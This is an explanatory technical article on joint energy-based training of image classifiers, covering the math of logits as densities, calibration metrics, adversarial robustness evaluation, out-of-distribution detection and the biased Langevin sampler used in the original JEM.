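# Joint energy-based training of classifiers and its effects on calibration, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection

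## Background: classifiers, energy functions and three tests of reliability

Joint energy-based training teaches one neural network both which label fits an input and how usual that input is among the training data. An ordinary classifier learns only the first. If it was trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles and is shown a photograph of a house number, it still has to spread its probability over those ten labels, and may well put nearly all of it on one. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) proposed joint training in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model* and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. They reported that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely than an ordinary classifier's, that it was harder to fool with deliberately altered inputs, and that it was better at recognizing inputs unlike its training data. Each of these properties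 has its own measure, and a model can easily score well on some of the measures for the wrong reasons.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier for K classes takes an input x, say an image, and produces K real numbers, one per class. These raw scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, so that the probability of class k is

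p(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)),

where fₖ(x) is the logit for class k. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and ship, and the logits for some image are 2, 1 and −1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.37, which add up to 10.48, and the probabilities come out at about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04.

Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, averaged over the training images. The image above contributes 0.35 if its correct label is cat and 3.35 if it is ship. Cross-entropy is also called log loss or negative log-likelihood. Below, a "standard classifier" is a network trained only with cross-entropy.

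Adding 10 to all three logits changes neither the probabilities nor the cross-entropy. Training on labels therefore determines the differences between logits but not their overall level, which a JEM uses to represent how usual the input is.

Most experiments with JEMs use small images. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each photograph 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 photographs reserved for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same format and size but 100 narrower classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of digits cropped from street photographs, also at 32 by 32 pixels. The most common version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers often shrink the photographs to save computation.

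### Energy functions

An energy-based model gives each input a single number, its energy E(x), and turns that number into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx.

Inputs with lower energy have higher density. The normalizing constant Z, also called the partition function, makes the density integrate to one over all possible inputs.

This form is attractive because the energy can be almost any function that outputs a single number, provided Z is finite, as Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models*. A designer can therefore use a classification network unchanged. Other density models need a special structure, such as a chain of invertible steps, to guarantee that their densities integrate to one.

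The drawback is that Z is a sum over all possible images, which has too many terms to compute. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colors), each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10^7398 possible images. Estimating the sum from random images hardly helps, because virtually all of them are noise, and the rare natural-looking ones, which ought to dominate the sum, would never turn up.

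Z cancels in the ratio of two densities, p(x₁)/p(x₂) = exp(E(x₂) − E(x₁)), so inputs can be ranked from usual to unusual without computing it. For example, an input whose energy is 2 lower than another's has about 7.4 times the density. Z is needed, however, to compute the probability of a test set, which is the usual way to check whether a density model is improving. Grathwohl and colleagues count the lack of this check among the main difficulties of working with energy-based models.

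Classification avoids computing a total over all possible inputs. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that one energy function over inputs and labels defines several distributions, depending on the divisor. Dividing exp(−E(x, y)) by its total over all inputs and labels gives the joint density of images and labels. Dividing it by its total over the labels for one image gives the probability of each label for that image. With ten classes, this second total has ten terms.

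### Calibration

A classifier's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to its top class. The classifier is calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a share p are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks are poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of a 110-layer network was well above its accuracy, while a small network of a much older design matched the two closely. They attribute this overconfidence partly to cross-entropy loss, because once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence.

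The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the n test predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |acc(m) − conf(m)|,

where nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m. Here is a made-up case with 100 predictions and three bins.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
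|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.115. Most of it comes from the top bin, where the classifier is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is an imperfect measure of calibration. Its value depends on the number of bins, and Grathwohl and colleagues use 20, while *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibration methods, uses 15. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists seven defects. Among them, the low-confidence bins may hold very few predictions, the standard version ignores every class but the top one, and the measured value for an unchanged model falls as the test set grows. The most serious defect is that a useless classifier can score perfectly. If 60% of the examples in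 a two-class problem belong to class 1, a model that gives class 1 a probability of 60% for every example has an ECE of zero.

Proper scoring rules close this loophole. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if forecasters who quote the probabilities they believe in can expect to do at least as well as with any other forecast, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), is strictly proper. To see why, take an event with true probability q and a forecast p. The expected squared error is

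q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. The expected log loss, −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), is also smallest only when p = q.

ECE has no such unique minimum. Suppose, to extend Lane's example, that half the inputs belong to class 1 with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.3. One model quotes 0.9 and 0.3 as appropriate, and another quotes the average, 0.6, every time. Both have an ECE of zero, given enough data. The Brier score separates them, at 0.15 for the first and 0.24 for the second, and so does log loss, at 0.47 and 0.67. (These Brier values follow Lane, who averages over the classes. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) adds the classes up instead, which would double them, so Brier scores from different papers are not always comparable.)

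Proper scores, however, mix calibration with accuracy. A JEM that is less accurate than a standard classifier can have a worse log loss even if its confidence matches its accuracy better. It therefore makes sense to read ECE alongside accuracy and at least one proper score.

### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The size of the change is commonly limited in either L-infinity or L2 distance. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of all squared differences. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual limits on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, and the usual L-infinity limit on ImageNet is 4/255. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed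 Attack Ensembles* (2022) tests defenses at these values.

The two limits permit quite different changes, so a robustness figure means very little unless the limit is given with it. The L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to move by that amount, which is an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5. The L2 limit allows a single value to move by half its range, about sixteen times what the L-infinity limit allows.

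Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attack has done its best within the limit. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the image or at a random point near it, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, and takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, the attack moves the image back to the nearest permitted point, and then it repeats. For an L-infinity limit one step is

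x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓ L)),

where L is the loss, α the step size and Π the move back.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues also used PGD for defense. Their adversarial training minimizes the network's average loss on the worst permitted version of each training image. In practice, they attack each batch of images with PGD and train the network on the results. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried. They also conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, because PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around an image all ended at similar losses.

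PGD turned out to overestimate robustness when used to test other people's defenses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced this to its fixed step size, which the user must choose well, and its use of the cross-entropy loss. When a classifier is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defense, dividing the logits by a constant, which changes none of the classifier's decisions, was enough to make PGD work again and lower the measured robustness.

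Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and it lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) made it the standard test on their public leaderboard, *RobustBench*. They also ask for further attacks tailored to particular defenses, because AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness.

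### Out-of-distribution detection

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some source other than the training data. A detector computes a score from the model, high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones, and flags any input that scores below a threshold. With a standard classifier, the score can be the classifier's confidence. With a model that has an energy, it can also be the density, up to the unknown constant Z.

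Papers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD one, with ties counting half. If three familiar images score 5, 4 and 2, and two OOD images score 3 and 1, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairings, so the AUROC is 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank OOD inputs above familiar ones, which does happen with density models.

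The result depends heavily on which out-of-distribution inputs the tester picks. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, SVHN images look very different from the training data, while CIFAR-100 images look similar but show different objects. An average over several such datasets can hide a failure on one of them.

### Hybrid models before JEM

Researchers usually evaluate image-generating models with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the features that a pretrained network computes from generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

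For decades researchers had hoped that modeling the inputs would also help with tasks such as learning from few labels, filling in missing data and calibrating uncertainty. By 2019 the results were disappointing. Hybrid models, which both generate and classify images, were much less accurate than ordinary classifiers. Grathwohl and colleagues reported CIFAR-10 accuracies of 70.3% for Residual Flow and 67.6% for Glow, compared with 95.8% for a Wide ResNet, an ordinary classifier. Both hybrids consist of invertible layers, which make the density computable but rule out the best classifier designs. Energy-based models do not have that restriction, and *A Theory of Generative ConvNet* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2016) had already derived one from a convolutional image classifier. *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models* (Du and Mordatch, 2019) then trained such models on CIFAR-10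 and on ImageNet at 32 and 128 pixels a side, generating images by Langevin sampling, which takes repeated noisy steps toward lower energy. The CIFAR-10 model with class labels had an FID of 37.9, compared with 25.5 for a good generative adversarial network of the time, and showed some resistance to PGD without any adversarial training. But it classified only 49.6% of the test images correctly. Grathwohl and colleagues attributed this to the model learning a separate density for each class, each with its own unknown normalizing constant, so the energies of different classes are not on a common scale and do not yield label probabilities.

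## How a classifier's logits define a density over inputs

A JEM has the same network as a standard classifier, with the same K logits and no extra parameters. Only the meaning of the logits changes. Grathwohl and colleagues take exp(fₖ(x)), which the softmax computes anyway, as the unnormalized density of the input x together with the label k:

p(x, k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Z, with Z = Σₖ ∫ exp(fₖ(x)) dx.

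The energy of an input-label pair is minus the input's logit for that label. The normalizing constant Z sums over all classes and integrates over all possible inputs, so the whole model has only one.

Adding up the joint density over the labels gives the density of the input alone:

p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z.

Setting this equal to exp(−E(x)) / Z gives the energy of the input:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) = −LogSumExp(f(x)),

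where log is the natural logarithm. In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and ship, the exponentials add up to 10.48, so the energy is −2.35. LogSumExp is a smooth version of the maximum. It is never below the largest logit and never more than log K above it, which is 2.3 for ten classes. An input thus has low energy whenever at least one of its logits is large.

Dividing the joint density by the density of the input gives the label probabilities:

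p(k | x) = p(x, k) / p(x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)).

Z cancels, leaving the ordinary softmax, so a JEM classifies with exactly the same computation as a standard classifier. The derivation is not specific to images. *Versatile Energy-Based Probabilistic Models for High Energy Physics* (Cheng and Courville, 2023) applies it to sprays of particles from a collider, and *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021) applies it to text.

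### The degree of freedom that cross-entropy ignores

A classifier with ten classes outputs ten logits, but its ten probabilities must add up to one, so only nine of them are free. The remaining degree of freedom is the common level of the logits. Rearranging the formulas above makes this explicit:

fₖ(x) = log p(k | x) − E(x).

Raising every logit of an input by the same amount therefore lowers its energy by that amount. Here are two inputs to a three-class classifier.

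| Logits | Class probabilities | Sum of exponentials | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 11.1 | −2.41 |
| 12, 11, 10 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | about 245,000 | −12.41 |

In a JEM, the second input has e^10 times the density of the first, or about 22,000 times.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding any function g(x) of the input to all the logits leaves every prediction and loss value unchanged but multiplies the unnormalized density at x by exp(g(x)). With a suitable g, the same classifier can have any density, including one that peaks on random noise. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates such a change in an image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the logits are meant to show which part of an image led to the decision.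 The altered network gives the same class probabilities as before, but its heatmaps consistently highlight the upper left corner.

Adding the same constant to every logit changes neither the cross-entropy loss nor its gradients. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, if the first class is correct, a small training step pushes the three logits in proportion to +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. These pushes add up to zero, as they do for any logits and any label. In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derive the consequence for a network's last layer, which multiplies learned features by a weight matrix to produce the logits. For each feature, the sum of its weights over all classes determines how the feature affects the average logit. Gradient descent on cross-entropy leaves these sums at their random initial values. With weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step,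 the sums decay exponentially toward zero at a rate that does not depend on the data. Kunin and colleagues confirmed the prediction on an image classifier trained on a reduced version of ImageNet.

If the sums and the constant offsets in the last layer have all reached zero, the average logit is zero for every input, and the energy depends only on the differences between the logits. Three equal logits give a LogSumExp of 1.10, while logits of 6, 0 and −6 give 6.00, which means about 134 times the density. An image that the network classifies decisively therefore gets a high density, however rare such images are in the training data. The density implied by a standard classifier is a by-product of how it was initialized, regularized and trained to separate classes. It may still help to flag unfamiliar inputs, which is why some detectors use the LogSumExp of standard classifiers, but nothing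 in the training makes it match the distribution of the data.

### What the hidden generative model is

Any classifier defines some joint density over inputs and labels, and in this sense Grathwohl and colleagues are right that there is "a generative model hidden within every standard discriminative model". But training a network only to predict labels does not ensure that this density matches the distribution of its inputs.

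Srinivas and Fleuret tested the density defined by the logits of a standard classifier with 78% accuracy on CIFAR-100. They added random noise to the images and computed exp(fₖ(x + noise) − fₖ(x)), where fₖ is the logit for class k. This is the ratio of the noisy image's density to the original's within that class. On average, the noisy images had higher density than the originals.

Ordinary training evidently still leaves some class structure in the implied density, though Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why. They also changed random inputs step by step to increase the logit for a chosen class. None of the results looked realistic, but a separately trained classifier recognized the intended class in 59% of them. Adding a training penalty that fits the slopes of the log density to the data raised this recognition rate to 73%, while the network's own accuracy fell to 72%. A simpler penalty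 on large gradients, which involves no density model, raised the recognition rate to 80%. *AutoCLIP* (2023), which uses LogSumExp to adjust a classifier for images and text, cautions that the energy interpretation works best for networks trained with an energy-based loss.

### Splitting the likelihood

To give the density a meaning, Grathwohl and colleagues train the network to maximize the joint likelihood of the training images and their labels. They split its logarithm into two terms:

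log p(x, k) = log p(k | x) + log p(x).

The label term, log p(k | x), is the negative cross-entropy, and both it and its gradient can be computed exactly. The density term, log p(x), contains log Z, and estimating the gradient of log Z requires samples from the model. In practice, a sampler run for a limited number of steps produces only approximate samples, so the gradient estimate is biased.

The joint log-likelihood can also be split as log p(x | k) + log p(k). The two splits would be equivalent with exact gradients, but with approximate gradients the choice determines which terms contain the error. Grathwohl and colleagues mainly wanted a good classifier, so they chose the split that keeps sampling error out of the label term, log p(k | x). Sampling error can still affect classification indirectly, because both terms train the same weights.

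The class-conditional model of Du and Mordatch, as mentioned earlier, has a separate unknown constant for each class:

p(x | k) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Zₖ.

Classifying an image with a model that normalizes each class's density p(x | k) separately requires subtracting log Zₖ from each logit and adding the log of the class frequency before applying the softmax. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 0, the classes are equally common, and the three values of log Zₖ are 5, 3 and 3. The corrected logits are −3, −2 and −3, so the second class is the most likely, with probability 0.58. Without the correction, the first class would be the most likely, with probability 0.665. Training cannot remove the need for this correction, because adding a constant to one class's logit for every input raises log Zₖ by the same amount and leaves p(x | k) unchanged.

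| Change to the logits | Standard classifier | Class-conditional model | JEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to all logits of one input | No effect | Changes the densities | Changes the density |
| Add a constant to one class's logit for every input | Changes the label probabilities | No effect | Changes the label probabilities and the density |
| Add the same constant to all logits of every input | No effect | No effect | No effect |

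Grathwohl and colleagues compared the two objectives on CIFAR-10. Their JEM reached 92.9% accuracy, but only 30.1% when they trained it on log p(x | k) + log p(k) instead (random guessing gives 10%). The second objective also produced worse images, with an FID of 61.8 compared with 38.4.

This ablation shows that a JEM needs the exact label term to classify well. It does not show that the density term helps, because both versions have one. The relevant comparison there is with the same network trained on cross-entropy alone, which reached about 93.6%, so the density term cost roughly 0.7 percentage points. (The 95.8% quoted earlier for an ordinary classifier is for a network with batch normalization, which rescales internal values using the statistics of the current batch. Grathwohl and colleagues had removed it.)

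Leaving out cross-entropy does not always reduce accuracy this much. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) trained a single energy function over features and labels together, with one shared constant and no cross-entropy term. They used energy discrepancy, which compares each record with randomly altered copies instead of sampling from the model. Accuracy was 82.0% on small tables and 83.3% on large ones, compared with 82.9% and 85.4% for a JEM trained with energy discrepancy plus cross-entropy. The collapse to 30.1% is therefore probably largely due to the separate constants, the biased sampling or both. However, tables are much simpler than images, and this experiment cannot separate the two causes.

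### What the density term can add in principle

Suppose first that data and network capacity are unlimited and that training finds the best possible solution. Expected log loss is smallest only at the true probabilities, so cross-entropy alone leads to the true p(k | x), which is perfectly calibrated.

The density term is optimal when the model's density equals the true p(x). Adding the same amount to every logit for a given input leaves the label probabilities unchanged, so the network can reach this optimum and that of the classification term together. It does so when each logit equals the logarithm of the true joint density plus a constant. In this ideal case, the density term ties the energy to p(x) without affecting the label probabilities. Any improvement in p(k | x) must therefore come from finite data, limited capacity or the path that optimization takes.

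This argument covers only inputs that the data distribution can produce. If an animal classifier is given an image of a house number, cross-entropy does not constrain the label probabilities. A perfectly trained density term would give the image a very high energy, but it would not determine the label probabilities either. The density term therefore provides a new score for out-of-distribution detection even in the ideal case, but it can only affect calibration and adversarial robustness indirectly.

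The density term affects the classifier only if the two share weights. A network could instead have two separate branches, one computing log p(k | x) and the other −E(x), whose outputs are added to give the logits. This is a valid JEM, but the density term trains only the energy branch, so the classifier learns what it would have learned without it. *A Geometric View of Conjugate Priors* (2010) makes the same point about older hybrid models, in which a prior ties the parameters of a generative model to those of a classifier. If the prior makes the two sets of parameters independent, the hybrid is purely a classifier.

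With shared weights, the density term can change which features the network learns. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained 11 JEMs with the same architecture and data, varying the weight of the density term from 0 to 1. They tested the ImageNet models on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. As the weight rose, the models classified more of these pictures by shape, up to about 70% for the best hybrids, compared with about 96% for people. They explain that local texture is often enough to predict a label, whereas a density model must also give low density to images whose parts do not fit together. On CIFAR-10, the predicted probabilities came closest to the spread of answers from many human labelers at a weight of 0.8, although any method that softens overconfident predictions could have a similar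 effect.

Joint training may also help when data is limited, according to a statistical argument in *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024). If a model can represent the true joint distribution, fitting inputs and labels together estimates the shared parameters with no more variance than fitting labels alone, because the inputs also carry information about those parameters. If the model is too simple, fitting the inputs moves the parameters away from the best classifier. A density term should therefore help most when a flexible network has few training examples. However, the argument assumes exact maximum likelihood, which a JEM trained with approximate samples does not achieve.

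d'Hondt and colleagues provide a fairly direct test, since they trained the same network with and without a density term. They used five large tables, with roughly 8,000 to 65,000 training rows each, and 24 small ones with at most 2,000 rows in total.

| Training | Large: accuracy | Large: log loss | Large: ECE | Small: accuracy | Small: log loss | Small: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 85.3% | 0.350 | 0.019 | 82.2% | 1.523 | 0.146 |
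| JEM, energy discrepancy | 85.4% | 0.342 | 0.015 | 82.9% | 0.858 | 0.121 |
| JEM, Langevin sampling | 82.7% | 0.481 | 0.042 | 83.2% | 0.493 | 0.077 |

The results fit the theory. On large tables, the density term made little difference when trained with energy discrepancy and made results worse with Langevin sampling. On small tables, it helped with both methods, mainly by making the probabilities more accurate.

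However, the baseline was weak. On the small tables, predicting the overall class frequencies for every input gives a log loss of 0.828, which is better than the network trained on cross-entropy alone. d'Hondt and colleagues used almost none of the usual guards against overfitting, such as early stopping or weight decay, and they describe the density term as a regularizer. A regularizer that takes less compute might have given the network the same benefit. XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, had a log loss of 0.389 and an ECE of 0.056 on these tables, better than either JEM.

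The result was less favorable on images. Grathwohl and colleagues trained on only 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images, where the statistical argument would favor a JEM, but the JEM reached 74.9% accuracy and the standard classifier reached 78.0%. Adding the rest of the training set as unlabeled images, which only the density term can use, improved the JEM's calibration but not its accuracy.

Optimization may also matter, and the formulas do not obviously favor lower confidence. With the logits 2, 1 and 0 again, and the first class correct, cross-entropy pushes the correct logit up by 0.335 and the others down by 0.245 and 0.090. These pushes fade as the probability of the correct class approaches one. On a real image, the density term adds upward pushes equal to the class probabilities, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The total is exactly 1 for the correct logit and 0 for the others, however confident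 the network already is. Only contrastive samples, which are inputs generated during training, counter this effect. The density term pushes their logits down, the largest one most. Whether a JEM ends up less confident than a standard classifier therefore depends on these samples.

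## The original training procedure and why it diverges

### Two opposed pushes on the energy

To raise the log density of a training image, log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z, it is not enough to lower the image's energy, since lowering all energies equally changes no density. The gradient with respect to the network's weights therefore has two parts. The first, −∇E(x), comes from ordinary backpropagation. Song and Kingma derive the second by differentiating under the integral:

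∇ log Z = (1/Z) ∫ ∇ exp(−E(x′)) dx′ = −∫ p(x′) ∇E(x′) dx′.

The model's own density p(x′) appears because exp(−E(x′)) / Z is its definition. The integral is thus an average over images drawn from the model. With ⟨ ⟩ for that average, the gradient of the log density is

∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x) + ⟨∇E(x′)⟩.

A training step along this gradient pushes the energy down at the training image and up at images that the model generates.

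Suppose only three images exist, A, B and C, all with energy 0, so the model gives each a probability of 1/3. In the training data, two thirds of the images are A and one third are B. If training could adjust each energy separately, the data would push A's energy down with strength 2/3 and the samples would push it up with strength 1/3, for a net push of −1/3. The pushes on B would cancel, and C would get a net push of +1/3. Training would settle only as the model's probabilities approached 2/3, 1/3 and 0. But if the sampler never produced C, nothing would raise C's energy, however low it was.

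In code, the density term becomes a loss to minimize:

E(x) − E(x̂) = LogSumExp(f(x̂)) − LogSumExp(f(x)),

where x̂ is a contrastive sample. The pseudo-code that Grathwohl and colleagues printed has the two LogSumExp terms the other way round and adds the result to the cross-entropy loss. In that order the expression is a quantity to maximize, and minimizing it would raise the energy of real images. Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models*, rebuilt the original JEM on CIFAR-10 and gives the loss with the sign that lowers the energy of the data.

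### One update of the original algorithm

The network is a WRN-28-10 (a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the basic width) without batch normalization.

1. The program draws a batch of labeled images, scales their pixel values to between −1 and 1, adds a little Gaussian noise and computes the cross-entropy loss.
2. It draws starting images from the replay buffer, a store of images generated in earlier updates. With probability 5% it replaces a starting image with uniform random noise.
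3. It moves each starting image 20 times by x̂ ← x̂ − ∇ₓE(x̂) + 0.01 · z, where z is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, and the weights stay fixed.
4. It computes the contrastive loss E(x) − E(x̂), adds it to the cross-entropy and updates the weights once.
5. It puts the generated images back in the buffer.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Buffer size | 10,000 images |
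| Restart rate | 5% |
| Langevin steps per update | 20 |
| Step size | 1 |
| Langevin noise (standard deviation) | 0.01 |
| Noise added to training images | 0.03 |
| Training length | 150 epochs (passes through the data) |
| Optimizer | Adam, learning rate 0.0001, multiplied by 0.3 after epochs 50 and 100 |

The buffer lets a sequence of Langevin steps, called a chain, continue over many updates. Knopov used batches of 64, so an epoch has 781 updates, during which the program draws each stored image about five times. At a 5% restart rate, a chain lasts 20 draws on average, or 400 Langevin steps spread over about four epochs. The weights keep changing during that time, so each chain runs under many different energy functions.

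Grathwohl and colleagues also tried generating images by picking a class first and then following the gradient of that class's logit. The images looked better, but the classifier's accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 92.9% when the chains followed the gradient of the LogSumExp of all the logits, so they kept the LogSumExp method.

### A sampler close to plain gradient ascent

Langevin sampling draws from a density by combining a pull toward low energy with random noise. In its valid form, one step is

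x ← x − (α/2) ∇ₓE(x) + noise with variance α.

The images end up distributed according to p(x) if the steps are small enough, there are enough of them and some regularity conditions hold. This also depends on a single number, α, setting both the pull toward lower energy and the noise. Every chain would move to a nearby energy minimum without the noise and scatter everywhere without the pull.

The original JEM sets the two separately. In this notation it uses α = 2, which is the step size of 1 in the table because the pseudo-code leaves out the factor of one half. The noise has standard deviation σ = 0.01, so its variance is 0.0001 instead of 2. To see which density such a chain would sample, rewrite the pull as

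(α/2) ∇ₓE(x) = (σ²/2) ∇ₓ[(α/σ²) E(x)].

This is a valid Langevin step of size σ² for the energy (α/σ²) E(x). For small steps, the stationary density, meaning the one that an endless chain would settle into, is therefore proportional to

exp(−(α/σ²) E(x)) ∝ p(x)^(α/σ²) = p(x)^20,000.

If one image has an energy 0.001 lower than another, its density under the model is 0.1% higher. Under a chain with this stationary density, its density would be e^20 (about 485 million) times that of the other image.

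In physics terms, the sampler runs at a temperature of 1/20,000 when it should run at 1. *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019) shows that a temperature T multiplies the noise by √T. As the temperature approaches zero, Langevin sampling becomes gradient descent on the energy, as *Generative VoxelNet* (2020) points out. This is the same as gradient ascent on the density. Raising the density to the power of 20,000 describes what an endless chain with small steps would sample from, but a JEM's chains are finite and their steps may be too large. The noise is still small. Over 20 steps it adds up to a standard deviation of about 0.045 per pixel value, or 2% of the range from −1 to 1.

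Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that their sampler is no longer valid and explain why they accept this. With α = 2, valid noise would have a standard deviation of 1.41, which would obscure the image. Shrinking α to match the noise of 0.01 would make each gradient update 20,000 times smaller, so 20 steps' worth of movement would take about 400,000 steps. Tuning the step size and noise separately remains common. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) does so and calls the result "an efficient but biased sampler".

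Knopov's experiments suggest that the noise matters little during training. Two runs used the original sampler, and two used a variant that leaves out the noise in every other step. The variant made no consistent difference to accuracy, out-of-distribution detection or the epoch at which training collapsed. However, when Knopov generated images from scratch with 1,000 steps, the variant's FID was about five points worse. Yang and Ji (2021), in *JEM++*, go further and treat the noise as incidental. They describe training as a contest in which the sampler looks for the input with the lowest energy and the weight update then raises that energy. PGD and adversarial training interact in a similar way.

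The temperature also affects what the energies mean. If the chains reached their stationary density, training would fit p(x)^20,000 to the data instead of p(x), and the energy differences would be 20,000 times too small to be differences in log density. Knopov's measurements are compatible with compressed energies. At 14 checkpoints from the two runs with the original sampler, the average energies of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images never differed by more than 0.24. For images with 3,072 values, a 1% difference in density per value would add up to a difference of about 30 in log density. Raising a density to a power does not change how it ranks inputs, but the ranking is not guaranteed to be correct because the chains stop early.

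### Persistent chains and short ones

A chain can start from a training image, from noise or from where an earlier chain stopped. The last option is called persistent contrastive divergence, and the replay buffer is a version of it with many chains. Grathwohl and colleagues considered short-run chains as an alternative, which start from noise at every update and take a fixed number of steps.

Short-run chains needed at least 80 steps per update for reasonably stable training, and the models still diverged late in training. Persistent chains needed only 20 steps, so they were four times as fast, but they were noticeably less stable. They also added two settings that affect stability, the buffer size and the restart rate, and Grathwohl and colleagues found no general way to choose them. They recommend short-run chains whenever there is enough computing time, although their own published models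 use persistent chains.

Neither kind of chain comes close to convergence at these lengths. In *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) trained image models whose chains approximately converged. This took about 500 steps per update with persistent chains, or about 20,000 with chains started from noise. They kept the gradient term and the noise in the ratio that Langevin sampling requires, and updated the weights with plain gradient descent because Adam seemed to interfere.

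| Procedure | Start | Steps | Gradient multiplied by | Noise (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original JEM | Buffer | 20 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Nijkamp and colleagues, short-run | Noise | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Nijkamp and colleagues, convergent | Buffer | 500 | 0.00011 | 0.015 |

The convergent procedure has about as much noise per step as a JEM, but it multiplies the gradient by a number roughly 9,000 times smaller. (The actual movements differ by less than this if the convergent network has learned steeper energies.)

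### What a network learns from unfinished chains

Training can appear stable without convergence because the network adapts to its sampler. When generated images have higher energy than real ones, the next updates tend to steepen the energy surface, so chains reach low energy faster. The updates tend to flatten the surface when generated images have lower energy. Nijkamp and colleagues found that stable training alternates between the two. When chains start from noise images and little noise is added at each step, training adjusts the network's gradients until each chain travels just far enough to turn a noise image into a realistic one, in nearly a straight line. Training with more steps does not make the chains explore more, because each step becomes proportionally shorter.

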